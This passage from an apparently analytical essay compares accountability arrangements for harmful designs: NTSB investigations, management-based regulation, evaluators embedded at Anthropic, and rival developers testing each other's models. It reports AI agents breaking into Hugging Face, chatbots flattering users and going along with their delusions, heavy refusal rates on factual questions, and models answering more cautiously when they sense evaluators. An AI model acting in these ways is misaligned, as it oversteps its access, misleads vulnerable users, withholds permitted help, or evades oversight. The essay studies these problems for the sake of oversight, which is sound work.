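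That defence works less well when only one party has the relevant information. TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996 after vapour in a fuel tank ignited. Boeing had studied overheating around the same tank in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but investigators did not receive the study until 1999. The delay may not have been deliberate, because the study came from the military side of the company. But neither the airline nor the pilots' union had seen the study, so they could not have told investigators about it.

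The board can punish parties that break its rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company publicly blamed the driver, who had been using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The board later found that the driver had been distracted and had relied too much on Autopilot, but also that Autopilot had steered the car off course and that Tesla's way of checking drivers' attention was ineffective. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about another investigation because the company had discussed it with reporters. Expelling a manufacturer can hinder an investigation, because the manufacturer may be the only one that can explain its data. In an earlier crash involving Autopilot, investigators had needed Tesla's own software to read the car's records.

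The board also can't order repairs. It issues recommendations and records whether it considers the response acceptable. In 2021 its chair complained that Tesla had not formally answered recommendations from four years earlier.

Social media has had at least one somewhat similar inquiry. Coglianese and Crum describe how a London coroner examined the death of a 14-year-old girl who had seen algorithmically recommended posts about suicide and self-harm. A senior Pinterest executive reportedly said that the app was "not safe" when the girl used it. A child psychologist reviewed the material, and the coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. The company could describe its service without deciding whether the service had played a part.

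### Safety plans and what they achieved

The party system starts after an accident, whereas management-based regulation is meant to prevent accidents by making firms identify and manage their own risks. Firms do the work and make most of the judgements, so the results indicate how much a duty to look for risks can achieve with fairly light supervision.

In the 1990s, 14 US states had laws that made factories examine how they used toxic chemicals and draw up plans to use or release less. The factories generally did not have to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared records from about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws, before and after the laws took effect. She found that the laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent.

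This is a large effect for a law that required little more than a plan, but it seems to have lasted only about six years, perhaps because plants made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them. Reducing waste can also save a factory money on chemicals, so managers may have been glad to make some changes. A developer looking for ways to make its chatbot less flattering, however, may find only changes that drive users away.

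The factories also reported the figures themselves, and the reporting rules could exaggerate progress. For many uses, a plant had to report its releases of a chemical only if it used at least 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that cut its use from 11,000 pounds to 9,000 could stop reporting, and its releases would appear to fall to zero. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts, one of the states with a planning law. Pounds are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

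Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) studied a stricter rule, which the US Food and Drug Administration introduced for juice makers in 2001. Each company had to work out where germs might get into its juice, control those points and keep records that inspectors could read. They estimated that the rule prevented about 460 to 510 illnesses a year, compared with the government's prediction of at least 6,000.

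Part of that gap may come from incomplete counts, because many people with food poisoning never see a doctor and investigators don't trace every case to its source. Juice outbreaks are also rare enough that a few bad years can change the estimate a lot. Besides planning, the rule set a performance standard, which required companies to treat juice so that the number of dangerous germs fell by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore can't show how much the planning achieved by itself.

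Both studies suggest that making firms look for hazards can reduce harm, at least for a time. But in both, the regulator already knew which harm it wanted to reduce and had some way to count it. A law could require the developer of a companion chatbot to write a plan to prevent emotional dependence. Unless someone else decided how to measure dependence, the developer could choose a measure on which it was already doing well.

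### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading developer let outsiders work inside the company. He argued that developers should slow down, and that nobody could verify a slowdown unless third-party evaluators had "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

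Anthropic said it would start giving outside evaluators permanent access immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, they would also have desks and badges, and could tell the public what access they had not received. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours.

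Anthropic kept the right to redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not to remove a finding just for being unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked two critics about these terms. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

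METR, the non-profit that became the first of these evaluators to publish, had already worked under weaker terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn beforehand without the public finding out. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced which redactions it chose to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

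Anthropic did have a veto over a review published on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they had agreed to do the review before the new arrangement, and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company has little reason to redact a review based on a document it wrote itself.

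The new access produced much more sensitive material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

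When a committee of British MPs asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, told the MPs on 4 December that Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off the company would keep under review.

Chiodo's objection is therefore partly right, but he goes too far in treating redaction as fatal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So outsiders used Anthropic's private data to publicly question one of its judgements. METR also told readers which kinds of evidence were missing.

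They still have to trust METR about what that evidence showed. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the unredacted report and say whether the conclusions follow from it, without revealing secrets to Anthropic's competitors. This would resemble the back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors and probably do more for public confidence than removing a few redactions.

The other main objection is that auditors may come to like the people whose work they have to criticise. Chiodo imagines this happening at staff drinks on Friday nights, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and that precedent gives the objection some support. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors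 had missed so much. He reported in 2009 that they were too deferential to the banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

But keeping evaluators away from staff would remove much of their value. Chiodo himself says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A better safeguard is to move evaluators to another company after a few years, as bank regulators do with senior examiners, and to have someone who doesn't work on site review their conclusions.

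Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine that role's work. An audit team of machine-learning engineers might understand how a company trains its models but have nobody who could question the people who decide how the chatbot should talk to a lonely user.

A model may also respond to evaluators who work from inside the company as if they were company staff, and so give them the slightly more cautious answers that Transluce found. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't appear to detect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations can't reveal a new problem before it happens.

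Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets these conditions fairly well. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion building capacity for this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose business if it made customers nervous about a leading model.

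All of this work also concentrates on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require large developers to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports, but it deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legally requiring evaluators inside companies. Those evaluators would not examine whether a chatbot slowly isolates its users unless someone widened their remit. Their access would suit that job well, because a psychologist inside the company could study usage records that no outside researcher can see.

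### Rivals testing each other's models

A competing developer already has much of the skill that outside auditors lack. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's models answered more questions but got more wrong. The companies had balanced caution and usefulness differently, and a company that tests only its own models can easily take its own choice for granted.

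Anthropic's tests also covered sycophancy, which OpenAI had not measured before releasing the flattering GPT-4o update a few months earlier. Every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy. In some conversations with simulated users who seemed delusional, a model gently disagreed at first but went along with the delusion after a few more messages. Claude Opus 4 was among the worst, so Anthropic published a result that reflected badly on itself as well as its competitor. If OpenAI had given Anthropic the April update for a few days before release, these tests would have had a good chance of catching the problem.

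They would have been much less useful for explaining it. Neither company gave the other its training records or its models' internal numbers, and it is hard to imagine either doing so. Each company also knows how to get the best results from its own models, which can make a competitor's model look worse than it is. The exercise covered models already in use, so it could not stop a bad release.

Relations between competitors are fragile too. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in early August, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, although OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this had nothing to do with the joint tests. Two companies that test each other regularly might instead become too lenient, since each knows that the other will publish next. They may also share blind spots, like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment, since their engineers read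 the same papers and often move between the companies.

A more ambitious proposal would have developers write binding rules for one another. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms have to join. FINRA writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas would give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers over AI developers. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would approve the Forum's rules. Companies could lend safety staff to the committees that write audit rules, and the Forum could fine a developer or suspend its model.

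Compulsory membership would address one of the strongest reasons not to repair a harmful design, the fear of losing customers to a company that hasn't repaired its own. Thomas also makes a good case that such a body could update its rules much faster than Congress. But FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and his AI body would have perhaps a dozen, all of them powerful. He accepts that this makes capture a danger, and suggests independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. He would also limit the body to catastrophic risks. Letting the members write the standard for a harm like flattery would be unwise, because they may all profit from the same design.

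### Who does which task

These arrangements divide the work as follows:

| Arrangement | Who finds the harm | Who explains it | Who repairs it | Who confirms the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated certification, as with the 737 MAX | Mostly the manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's own employees |
| NTSB party system | The board, after an accident | The board's staff, using facts that the parties help to establish | The manufacturer, if it accepts the board's advice or a regulator orders it to | A regulator, while the board records whether its advice was followed |
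| Management-based regulation | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm, with varying checks by inspectors |
| Evaluators inside a developer | The developer's staff and the evaluators | Both, using the developer's records | The developer | The developer and the evaluators, though the public may not see the evidence |
| Developers testing each other's models | The developer and its competitor | Mostly the developer that made the model | The developer that made the model | The developer, and its competitor if it repeats the tests |

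The maker carries out the repair under every arrangement. The party system gives outsiders the most control over the explanation, which is where it is most important to challenge a company's account of a design-level harm. But the party system is slow and starts only after an accident, while evaluators inside a company can raise a concern before release.

An AI version of the party system could investigate serious harms that evaluators had missed. If several users of a companion chatbot had psychotic episodes, the developer's engineers would retrieve the training records and run earlier versions of the model. The deployer would supply its system prompt, and clinicians would examine the conversations with the consent of the users or their families. The investigators would write the explanation themselves and publish the developer's objections alongside it. They would need legal power to preserve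 and obtain the records, because an AI company can delete old versions of a model.
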